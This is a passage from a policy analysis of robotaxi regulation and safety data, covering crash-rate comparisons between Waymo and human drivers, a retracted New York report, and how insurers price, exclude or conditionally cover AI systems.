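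The fixed fleet cap, the New York bill to ban robotaxis and the job argument for a monitor in Minneapolis have no such test. Safer robotaxis would make the drivers' problem worse, because more passengers would choose them. City Journal, a conservative magazine, applied this suspicion to Washington and doubted that the overdue safety study would change any leader's mind. Lewis George had said that Waymo was not safe enough and that the city was not ready for it, but by October 2026 her published objection concerned jobs. That change fits the magazine's suspicion, though a politician can honestly hold both views and stress the one that matters most at the time.

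Losing a livelihood is a real harm, and elected councils exist partly to weigh such harms, so critics are wrong to assume that a safety rule is discredited once they show it is meant to protect jobs. The stronger criticism is that a safety rule is a poor way to compensate drivers, because passengers face higher fares or no service and none of the money reaches people who have lost work. A charge on robotaxis to fund retraining would be more direct, and both versions of the Washington bill included one.

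The retraining money would have been small, however. For the first three years, the November revision would have put a quarter of the revenue left after running costs toward retraining displaced drivers for jobs in the autonomous vehicle industry. If each of the 800 cars drove 40,000 miles a year, they would bring in $2.4 million a year at 7.5 cents a mile, of which at most $600,000 would go to retraining. Split among 4,000 displaced drivers, that is at most $150 each a year.

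## Robotaxi crash data and the cost of delay

A city that keeps robotaxis out protects the incomes of its taxi and ride-hail drivers, but it also leaves people in cars driven by humans. The effect on injuries depends on how robotaxis' crash rate compares with that of human drivers, and much of the dispute over robotaxi safety has been about which human drivers to use for the comparison.

### Counting comparable crashes

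Raw crash counts are a poor way to compare robotaxis with human drivers, because human drivers report far fewer of their crashes. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact, so a robotaxi that scraped its underside while entering a parking lot counted as a crash. By contrast, more than half of American crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police, including about a third of those that injured someone.

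The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, tried to make robotaxi and human crash data comparable. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies had filed for July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on its side. Incidents in which an airbag deployed always counted, while those in which a person complained of pain but left the scene usually did not. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

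| Stage of screening | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicate reports | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes a person would have reported, or might have | 159 (22% of 736) |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo cars | 89 |
| Of these, crashes of Waymo cars with no driver | 64 |

Only Waymo had published its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Its driverless cars covered about 50 million miles and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

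| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. That result is based on two Waymo crashes, compared with the 1.9 expected of human drivers over the same distance. In San Francisco, the human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city, where people crash more often. Waymo's true advantage there is probably larger than the reported 35 percent.

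The result depends on the screening. If the researchers had counted all 372 driverless Waymo incidents among the 736, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Waymo's rate would match the human one only if they had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 incidents they set aside. Across all companies, police involvement appears in 16 percent of the reports they judged too minor to count. Adding that share of Waymo's 308 would bring its total to about 113 crashes, a rate still 44 percent below the human one.

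A harder problem is that the companies write the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read the descriptions and checked its answers against other fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes the points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model, relying on the company's wording, identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. The IIHS researchers also used coded fields such as airbag deployment, which gives some protection against the effect of the companies' wording.

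Injury figures also overstate how well driverless cars drive, because empty cars have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. Automated vehicles' crashes are less likely to cause an injury than human drivers' crashes, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of that gap. Fewer injuries are a real benefit, but this part of the reduction doesn't come from better driving.

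### Insurance claims and Waymo's own count

Claims against a car's owner can be counted without interpreting crash descriptions, so they provide a separate check on safety. Swiss Re, which sells insurance to insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million driverless miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so old cars explain little of the gap. Insurers can use such records to set prices.

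These reductions are larger than the IIHS one partly because a liability claim usually means that somebody blames the Waymo, while the IIHS count includes crashes in which a human driver ran into it. Waymo's rate of rear-ending another car was 91 percent below the human rate, but its rate of being rear-ended was only 40 percent lower.

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 percent fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the distance covered. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, a difference of 55 crashes.

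Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS estimates 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report, but the same adjustment would raise the IIHS figure to only about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from Waymo's use of local data, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's cars have 90 percent fewer injury crashes in the city than its own human benchmark and 76 percent fewer than the IIHS one, but both comparisons rely on mileage data from Waymo.

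None of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow. Minneapolis gets a lot, as do Buffalo and Albany, which Governor Hochul's abandoned plan would have opened to robotaxis. The case for testing there first is therefore stronger than the case for excluding robotaxis from a city with mild winters.

### What ten million miles are worth

At the IIHS rates, human drivers have about 41 reportable crashes in ten million miles and Waymo's cars have about 13. Moving that much driving from people to Waymo avoids about 28 crashes, 12 of them with injuries. Allowing for chance in the Waymo count, the number avoided could be from 24 to 30. By Waymo's own figures, about two of the avoided crashes would have caused serious injury or death.

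The revised Washington bill would have allowed 800 robotaxis. At 40,000 miles a year each, they would cover 32 million miles, so a year's delay would mean about 89 more reportable crashes, including 39 with injuries. The council faced a trade-off between preventing these crashes and protecting the work of perhaps 4,000 drivers. The crash estimate assumes that Washington's drivers crash as often as those in the four cities and that the robotaxis are as safe as Waymo's. Its weakest assumption is that every robotaxi mile replaces one that a person would have driven.

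Some robotaxi riders would otherwise have taken the subway or stayed at home. Robotaxis also drive without passengers. Streetsblog (2026), a news site that favours transit and safer streets, reported that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, against 0.49 for Uber and Lyft in New York. At Waymo's rate, robotaxis that drive ten million miles carry passengers for 5.8 million of them. Private cars would have made the same trips in 5.8 million miles, and ride-hail cars in 8.7 million. The table applies these figures to the IIHS crash rates.

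| Assumption, per 10 million robotaxi miles | Human crashes avoided | Robotaxi crashes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each mile replaces a human-driven mile | 40.6 | 12.8 | 27.8 fewer |
| The same, at San Francisco's rates | 24.0 | 15.6 | 8.4 fewer |
| All trips replace ride-hail trips | 35.4 | 12.8 | 22.6 fewer |
| All trips replace private car trips | 23.7 | 12.8 | 10.9 fewer |
| Half replace private car trips, half are new | 11.9 | 12.8 | 0.9 more |
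| Each mile replaces a human-driven mile, but the operator has 6 crashes per million | 40.6 | 60.0 | 19.4 more |

If robotaxis draw their riders from private cars, at least 54 percent of their trips must replace private car trips for crashes to fall. The journalist David Zipper makes the general point in Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* that safer driving can still lead to more crashes if it adds enough miles. Waymo told Streetsblog that it wants to get people out of their own cars, but offered no evidence that it was doing so.

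The same article reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, so Waymo's arrival brought no visible improvement. That is weak evidence against the company, because its cars drove a small share of the area's miles. In 2024 Waymo's driverless cars drove 13.5 million miles in the San Francisco area and people drove about 10.5 billion, excluding freeways. Even if Waymo had prevented every crash in its share of the traffic, the citywide total would barely have changed.

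Other companies' cars may be much worse. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about 3,000 times per million miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Because this is a research system and not a commercial robotaxi, the results don't estimate any company's record. They do show that a system can be classed as Level 4, meaning it does the driving itself, and still drive much worse than a human.

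A good safety record can also change overnight, because a whole fleet can receive the same software. Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses after an update meant to fix the problem. Suppose a faulty update raised Waymo's rate to 10 crashes per million miles for a week. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported early in 2026, the fleet would have 40 crashes instead of five, which would cancel about three weeks of its advantage over human drivers. Sending the update to 5 percent of the cars first would limit the extra crashes to about two. A rule requiring staged updates would therefore be worth having even for the safest operator, and it wouldn't keep any cars off the road.

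### The retracted New York report

On 20 July 2026, three days before the IIHS study came out, the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and Open Plans, which campaigns to reduce driving, reported that Waymo's cars had more severe crashes than New York City's professional drivers. Schwartz is a former city traffic commissioner and taxi driver.

Robotaxis would mostly replace taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers, so Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* compared Waymo with them instead of with the average motorist. It reported that Waymo had 67 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than New York's for-hire vehicles. But Waymo's rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 1.5 times theirs, and its rate in the San Francisco Bay Area was more than three times theirs.

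The claim of 1.5 times compared the crash rate of Waymo's cars across the country since 2020 with that of New York's for-hire vehicles in 2025. Waymo had three such crashes in 220 million miles, or 0.014 per million, and the for-hire vehicles had 16 in 1.75 billion miles, or 0.009 per million. With so few crashes, the margins of error overlapped, and the report said the data could not rule out a comparable rate.

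Such a count may have little to do with a robotaxi's driving, as one of the three crashes shows. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes an empty Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a person driving a Tesla at 98 miles an hour hit the line of stopped cars. The crash killed someone in one of those cars, and that car bumped the Waymo. Crash counts normally include crashes regardless of fault, and the human figures do too. But with only three crashes, this one accounts for a third of the rate.

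The larger mistake, City Journal explained, was using two different definitions of "seriously injured". For all vehicles in New York, the researchers used a broad state formula that includes fractures and concussions. It gave 3,188 crashes with a death or serious injury, about 13 for every one of the 252 fatal crashes. For taxis and ride-hail cars, they used the city taxi regulator's category of "critical injury", which covers immediate threats to life and probable long-term disability. That gave 16 crashes, compared with 15 fatal ones, which would mean that professional drivers almost never seriously injure anyone without killing them.

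The mismatch also explains the report's claim that for-hire drivers are 14 times safer than the average New York driver, even though it found that they had slightly more injury crashes per mile. City Journal applied the citywide ratio of serious to fatal crashes to the for-hire drivers' 15 fatal crashes and estimated that they had about 190 serious ones. That would put their serious-crash rate at 0.11 per million miles, eight times Waymo's.

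The researchers retracted the safety analysis within weeks, after Waymo pointed out flaws. In a statement quoted in an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026), they blamed discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. The revised version found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles and 87 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 87 percent reduction nearly matches City Journal's factor of eight.

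| Comparison | Injury crashes | Serious or fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's figures, against all drivers where it operates | 82% fewer | 95% fewer |
| New York report, July version, against for-hire drivers | 67% fewer | 50% more |
| New York report, revised, against for-hire drivers | 62% fewer | 87% fewer |

Changing the benchmark made robotaxis look less beneficial but not dangerous, as changing the definition of a serious injury did. The benchmark still has a large effect. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoid about 31 injury crashes per ten million miles compared with all drivers. A 62 percent reduction compared with New York's professional drivers implies only 11 or 12, though New York's lower speed limits may explain part of the difference. If robotaxis mainly replace taxi and Uber trips, delay results in perhaps a third as many extra injury crashes as the comparison with all drivers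 suggests.

Waymo benefits from being compared with the average driver, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people, which makes its advantage look bigger. Waymo says it does not use taxi or ride-hail drivers because no public source gives their crashes and miles across a wide range of outcomes. Teoh and colleagues also use all drivers, because this shows how people actually drive, though they accept that a comparison with good drivers is also legitimate. Taxi owners and drivers benefit from a professional benchmark because it weakens the case for replacing them. Amy Witherite of Witherite Law Group, a personal injury firm, also took up the July claim, citing the report as proof of what she had long been saying about Waymo.

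The people behind the report had no obvious financial interest in taxis. Open Plans wants fewer cars of every kind. Schwartz had a novel coming out in August, *Autokill*, in which terrorists hijack self-driving cars, and the publicity may have helped it. But he told Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*, that he had felt completely safe on about a dozen Waymo rides. He expects robotaxis to become clearly safer than professional drivers, and worries about what will happen when ten companies want to enter the city.

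Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's early safety record "encouraging". It recommends that New York license only companies that compare their safety data with that of for-hire drivers. This condition has the merit of ending once a company produces the evidence, but no company can do so until the city publishes crash data for taxis and other vehicles under one definition. Waymo also can't collect driverless miles in New York while the law requires a person at the wheel. Its pilot there had no reported crashes, but all eight cars had drivers, so its record doesn't show how the cars would perform without them.

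### The RAND case against waiting

The best-known argument for early deployment predates these data. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled American road deaths over several decades. They compared allowing automated vehicles once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all scenarios, and in some the long-run difference was more than half a million lives. This is because slightly safer cars save a few people every year they are on the road, and the model assumed that they would keep improving after their introduction.

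A small fleet does not drive enough miles to show that it crashes 10 percent less often than human drivers. Showing this with the usual 95 percent confidence takes roughly 350 crashes, which at that rate means about 95 million miles, nearly twice what Waymo's driverless cars covered from 2021 to 2024. Two or three million miles are enough to show a 68 percent improvement. The 75,000 driverless miles in the Washington bill would have been too few for either, since human drivers have on average only 0.3 reportable crashes over that distance. A regulator who wants to allow a car that is 10 percent safer therefore has to trust the developer's simulations and safety case.

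Critics of early deployment also doubt that the cars would improve as smoothly as in the model. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down programmes. In one, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the other involved the robotaxi company Cruise. If a mediocre car provokes a ban, early deployment can delay better cars. Phil Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to companies asking for permission to break traffic rules on the grounds that their cars may one day save lives. Average safety figures can also hide a new danger to a particular group, such as children getting off a school bus.

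In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, complains that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the toll of human driving. Waymo is now well past RAND's 10 percent threshold, but whether it meets the 75 and 90 percent thresholds depends on the measure. The 68 percent reduction in the IIHS study meets neither, while the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes in Waymo's own figures meets both. RAND's argument matters most today for companies that are just starting.

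### What the Cruise suspension caught

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran a driverless car service in San Francisco that has since closed. In 2023 a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet, according to Streetsblog (2026). California then banned the company's driverless cars, according to *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*, and Cruise stopped driverless operation everywhere that October. Because Cruise had not fully reported the crash, NHTSA later reached a settlement with the company, called a consent order, that required it to take corrective steps.

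This hazard would barely have shown up in a crash rate, because a human driver caused the first collision and the event added only one crash to the total. The event was alarming because of how the car behaved afterwards, which other Cruise cars might have repeated in the same situation. The incomplete report mattered as much, since the federal crash database consists of what companies choose to describe. The suspension stopped a fleet whose faults regulators could not judge from the company's own account.

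California's suspension of Cruise was also narrow. Waymo kept operating and drove 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. If California had stopped every robotaxi company that year and people had driven those miles instead, the IIHS rates imply about 22 more reportable crashes. A drivers' union took a broader approach in its *Robotaxi Open Letter*, which lists the Cruise crash together with Waymo's recall of more than 1,200 vehicles over software that led to collisions with road barriers. Both were real failures, but Waymo's recall fixed the software, and the Cruise crash is evidence only about Cruise.

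### Miles that companies do not publish

Nobody outside Cruise could tell from the federal data whether its cars were crashing too often, because the federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles. The IIHS researchers found 41 reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, 32 of them in San Francisco. To match the human rate of 2.40 per million miles there, Cruise would have had to drive about 13 million driverless miles in the city, five times as many as Waymo drove there in 2022 and 2023 together. If it drove far fewer, its cars crashed more often than human drivers did.

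Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. A company gains by publishing a good record, and by waiting if its record is bad or it has too few miles for a stable rate. The public therefore sees only the best figures and may take them as typical of the industry. Jang avoided the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, but that method can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

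Without common data, companies and commentators choose their own comparisons. Tesla reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision for its supervised driving system, against about 0.7 million for a US benchmark. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that the system's safety depends partly on its human supervisor, and that such figures usually compare it with average drivers. Streetsblog (2026) noted in April that Bloomberg Intelligence had rated Tesla ten times safer than Waymo, while other reporting had found that Tesla's robotaxis performed badly. Waymo has also declined to publish findings from its testing in New York.

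Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, and by whether the car had a driver, a remote operator or neither. They also want one clean record per crash, and they want companies to stop blacking out entire crash descriptions. They warn that researchers cannot keep reading every description by hand as fleets grow. The June 2025 change raised the damage threshold for reports, which will remove many trivial scrapes, but it did not require companies to report mileage.

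Requiring robotaxi operators to report their mileage would cost them little, because they already track it, and would not burden a small entrant much more than a large one. Open Plans asks for operators' data, and City Journal, which attacked its report, calls that request reasonable. With comparable crash rates, a city could let the safer fleets grow and hold back the others. Washington's revised bill instead gave each operator the same limit of 200 cars, whether it had driven 270 million driverless miles or almost none.

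## Insurers: pricing, exclusions and conditions of cover

An insurer can treat each robotaxi operator differently, whereas Washington's revised bill would have treated them all alike. Without a hearing or vote, the insurer can charge a high or low price, refuse to cover a use, or cover it only if the operator takes certain precautions.

Insurers' choices about pricing, exclusions and conditions affect AI deployment because many businesses cannot operate without insurance. Customers routinely turn away suppliers who cannot show a policy. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the effect with oil shipping. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so shipowners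 stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports fell sharply.

Insurers' decisions to cover or exclude AI affect small firms most. Suppose a firm with 30 employees wants an AI agent to handle refunds. Each year the agent would save $50,000 but have a 1-in-200 chance of causing a $2 million claim, an expected loss of $10,000. If an insurer covers the agent for $15,000, the firm gains a safe $35,000. If the insurer excludes AI, the expected gain rises to $40,000, but a single claim could bankrupt the firm. A company running 1,000 such agents would expect five claims a year, costing $10 million against savings of $50 million, and could manage without a policy as long as the agents did not all fail together.

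### Pricing a short record

To price a new deployment, an insurer can look at its own claims and at the claims of others like it. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, combine the two with a credibility weight, Z, which runs from 0 to 1. Z is the weight on the deployment's own record, and the group average gets the rest. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* derives this version for self-driving cars:

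Z = nτ² / (nτ² + 1)

Here n is the number of claims the deployment has had, and τ² measures how much true claim rates vary between deployments. If the rates barely vary, the group average is close to each deployment's true rate, and Z stays low. A τ² of 0.25 means about two-thirds of deployments have claim rates between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical one.

If a new fleet causes one claim per million miles and its group averages two, the formula blends the logarithms of the two rates.

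| Miles driven | Expected claims (n) | Weight on own record (Z) | Rate the insurer uses | Excess over the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 1.88 | 88% |
| 4 million | 4 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 41% |
| 40 million | 40 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 7% |

The first row is an average, since a real fleet would have either no claims or one, and the formula is only approximate for such small counts. The insurer reasonably charges the new fleet nearly double because it cannot yet tell this fleet from an ordinary one. But the fleet with 40 million miles pays close to its true cost, which gives an established operator an advantage over an equally safe entrant.

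When a use has no comparison group, the insurer has no average to base the price on, so it must add a large margin for uncertainty or decline cover. Credibility pricing therefore favours uses that resemble past ones, even when an unfamiliar use would be safer.

### Waymo's record in four cities

The same paper applied an older method, Bühlmann–Straub, to 648 crashes of Waymo cars between June 2025 and April 2026. The method gives weight to miles instead of claims, so a long stretch without a claim also counts. The cars covered about 116 million miles, which the paper estimated from Waymo's published totals.

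| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 5.59 | | |

With τ² at 0.25, the simple formula would have given Austin's 74 crashes a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.12. The weights in the table are lower because the paper measured how much crash rates varied within each city, between quarters and software versions, instead of assuming that only chance moved them. At these weights, a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record gets half the weight, and even Phoenix had not reached that. An insurer using the blended rates would price Phoenix 51 percent above its own record and Austin 40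 percent below.

Liability claims against Waymo are much rarer than these crashes. The Swiss Re study found 11 in 25.3 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have to drive about 92 million miles before it had faced 40 claims.

The paper also forecast crash rates for cities where the model had no data, scoring how closely each city's roads, population and past crashes resembled those of the four cities with data. For Denver, which resembles both Austin and Phoenix, it forecast 0.98 crashes per million miles, with a 95 percent range of 0.20 to 3.9. Miami's forecast was lower, at 0.68, but its range was 0.05 to 11.3. An insurer that has to hold money against a bad outcome would probably rather cover Denver, because the upper end of its range is much lower.

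The forecasts are rough. Both are far below the four-city average of 5.59, probably because they leave out the effect of the software version behind nearly all the recorded crashes. In a test that predicted each city's crashes from the other three cities' data, the model that used resemblance between cities did no better than one that treated all cities as interchangeable. The paper's simulations suggest that insurers would need data from about twelve cities before using resemblance improved their predictions.

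Software updates make the record harder to use. Human drivers as a group change slowly, so last year's claims are a good guide to this year's, but a single update can change a whole robotaxi fleet overnight. If an operator has had 40 claims but the insurer counts only the four since its last major update, the weight falls from 0.91 to 0.50, and the safe fleet in the first table again pays 41 percent too much. An operator that fixes a dangerous fault could therefore lose part of its discount, unless it can show the insurer which miles still count.

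How much each update matters is still mostly unsettled, because the public data contain only three version labels, and one of them covers about 99 percent of the crashes. An operator could settle the question by sharing its mileage and claims for every update.

### Exclusions for generative AI

Insurers have crash records for robotaxis, but almost nothing comparable for chatbots and AI agents. Most business policies contained no wording on AI, so insurers were covering its mistakes without having charged for them. Lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares the situation with the 2000s, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses, excluded those losses, and then sold separate cyber insurance.

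Insurers worry most that one fault can cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer expects 100 a year and will almost never see more than 130. If all 10,000 firms use the same AI model and a single fault causes the claims, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $10 billion. Keeping $10 billion available at 8 percent a year would cost $800 million, eight times the average claims.

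The size of a single claim is also hard to predict. CSIS lists losses from AI-generated falsehoods and related failures ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers often don't know which AI systems a customer uses, either. A 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market found that their answers about AI were based mostly on opinion, because insurers collected little data on its use.

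The Insurance Services Office (ISO), the arm of the data company Verisk that drafts standard American policy wording, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the three main forms. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. Another removes only cover for advertising injury, and the third applies to products and finished work.

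The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, argues that exclusions keep insurers in the market, because underwriters who cannot exclude a risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. His argument is plausible for a hospital that uses AI in one department, since the hospital can keep cover for everything else.

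The wording excludes more than the risks that worried insurers. Matt Levin, head of research at the insurance seller Trades Coverage, notes that a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it could lose cover if that estimate contributes to a claim. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera that passes thousands of defective products. A camera that only sorts good parts from bad arguably creates no content, so the ISO forms might leave that failure covered while excluding the contractor's single estimate.

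W.R. Berkley, a large insurer, wrote a much wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because the person suing claims AI was involved. Berkley also excludes a customer's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

None of these exclusions ends when a developer produces evidence of safety, so a firm whose AI has worked without error for three years has the same gap in its cover as a firm that has just installed it. Analysts at Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings, expect insurers to start making exceptions for AI use, on condition that customers disclose it and auditors can check it.

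### How many policies carry them

In most of the United States, insurers must file new wording with state regulators, so counts of the new exclusions show only that insurers may use them. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage found 4,078 state filing records by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. A single insurer can account for many records, because it files separately in each state and for each kind of policy.

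*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) names W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG as early filers. Its headline claim that the exclusion is already on thousands of policies is based on the same filing records. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, and in July Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted Verisk's exclusion. Most insurers still had no AI wording in September, according to a think-tank report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

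State regulators have rarely objected. CSIS cites an April report by The Information, a technology news site, that they had approved more than 80 percent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by Big “I”, the association of American independent insurance agents, cites Insuraviews figures of 41 percent approved and under 1 percent refused. The Insuraviews approval rate is probably lower because it includes many filings that regulators had yet to decide. Regulators' reasons for refusing included overbroad wording, a missing definition of generative AI and conflicts with state AI laws.

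About 40 percent of the AI exclusions Insuraviews found applied to umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a customer's ordinary cover runs out. Insuraviews inferred that insurers were protecting their top layers of cover first, and expected exclusions in ordinary policies to follow. Seven insurers made over 60 percent of the filings, and Insuraviews said the pattern looked like "a coordinated market adjustment".

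Coordination would matter because customers cannot avoid an exclusion by shopping around if every insurer uses it. American insurers have a partial exemption from antitrust law, and they may share standard forms. But in 1993 the Supreme Court let a group of states proceed with part of a case alleging that insurers had used a boycott to force the Insurance Services Office (ISO) to narrow its standard liability policy. Insurers commonly share forms, and similar filings alone would not prove that they had agreed to use the same one.

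Competition may discourage insurers from adopting strict AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that strict exclusions make a policy less attractive and that some insurers may cover AI for a higher premium. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has an interest too, since it earns money by finding cover for its clients.

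So far the exclusions have not visibly slowed the use of AI. In a survey of contractors by the software company ServiceTitan, 38 percent reported a measurable business effect from AI in 2026, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Many customers probably do not know that they have lost cover. A firm that has not noticed an exclusion will not take more care or delay using AI because of it. The exclusion only shifts the loss from the insurer to the firm, or to the injured person if the firm cannot pay.

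### Cover tied to tests and audits

A few insurers instead cover AI on conditions. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has sold policies that pay when an AI system exceeds an agreed error rate. For example, the insurer and the customer might agree that a mortgage-screening tool will make no more than two errors per hundred files, and the insurer pays if it makes more. This works for tasks that a company repeats thousands of times and can mark as right or wrong, so it favours document checks over open-ended advice.

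The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, combines a safety standard called AIUC-1, an audit against that standard and an insurance policy. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports that the audit results determine whether a developer can buy cover and what it costs. In an interview with Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist compared this with cheaper insurance for cars with airbags. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, was the first customer with a policy backed by the standard. The certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

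A developer can meet these conditions by producing evidence, whereas evidence does not remove a blanket exclusion. But AIUC has a conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies they rated were paying them. AIUC's founders reply that a careless certificate would cost their own insurance business money. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps rather than passes to other insurers.

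This kind of cover is spreading but still small. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, began marking AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry of providers, and the insurer CFC added explicit AI wording to seven product lines. AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer and Armilla, another specialist, up to $25 million. Some of the new cover is also narrow. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT, which is how most small firms use AI.

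Lack of demand is not the obstacle to AI cover. The Geneva Association, an international insurance think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries in 2025. More than 90 percent wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it.

### What insurers want from lawmakers

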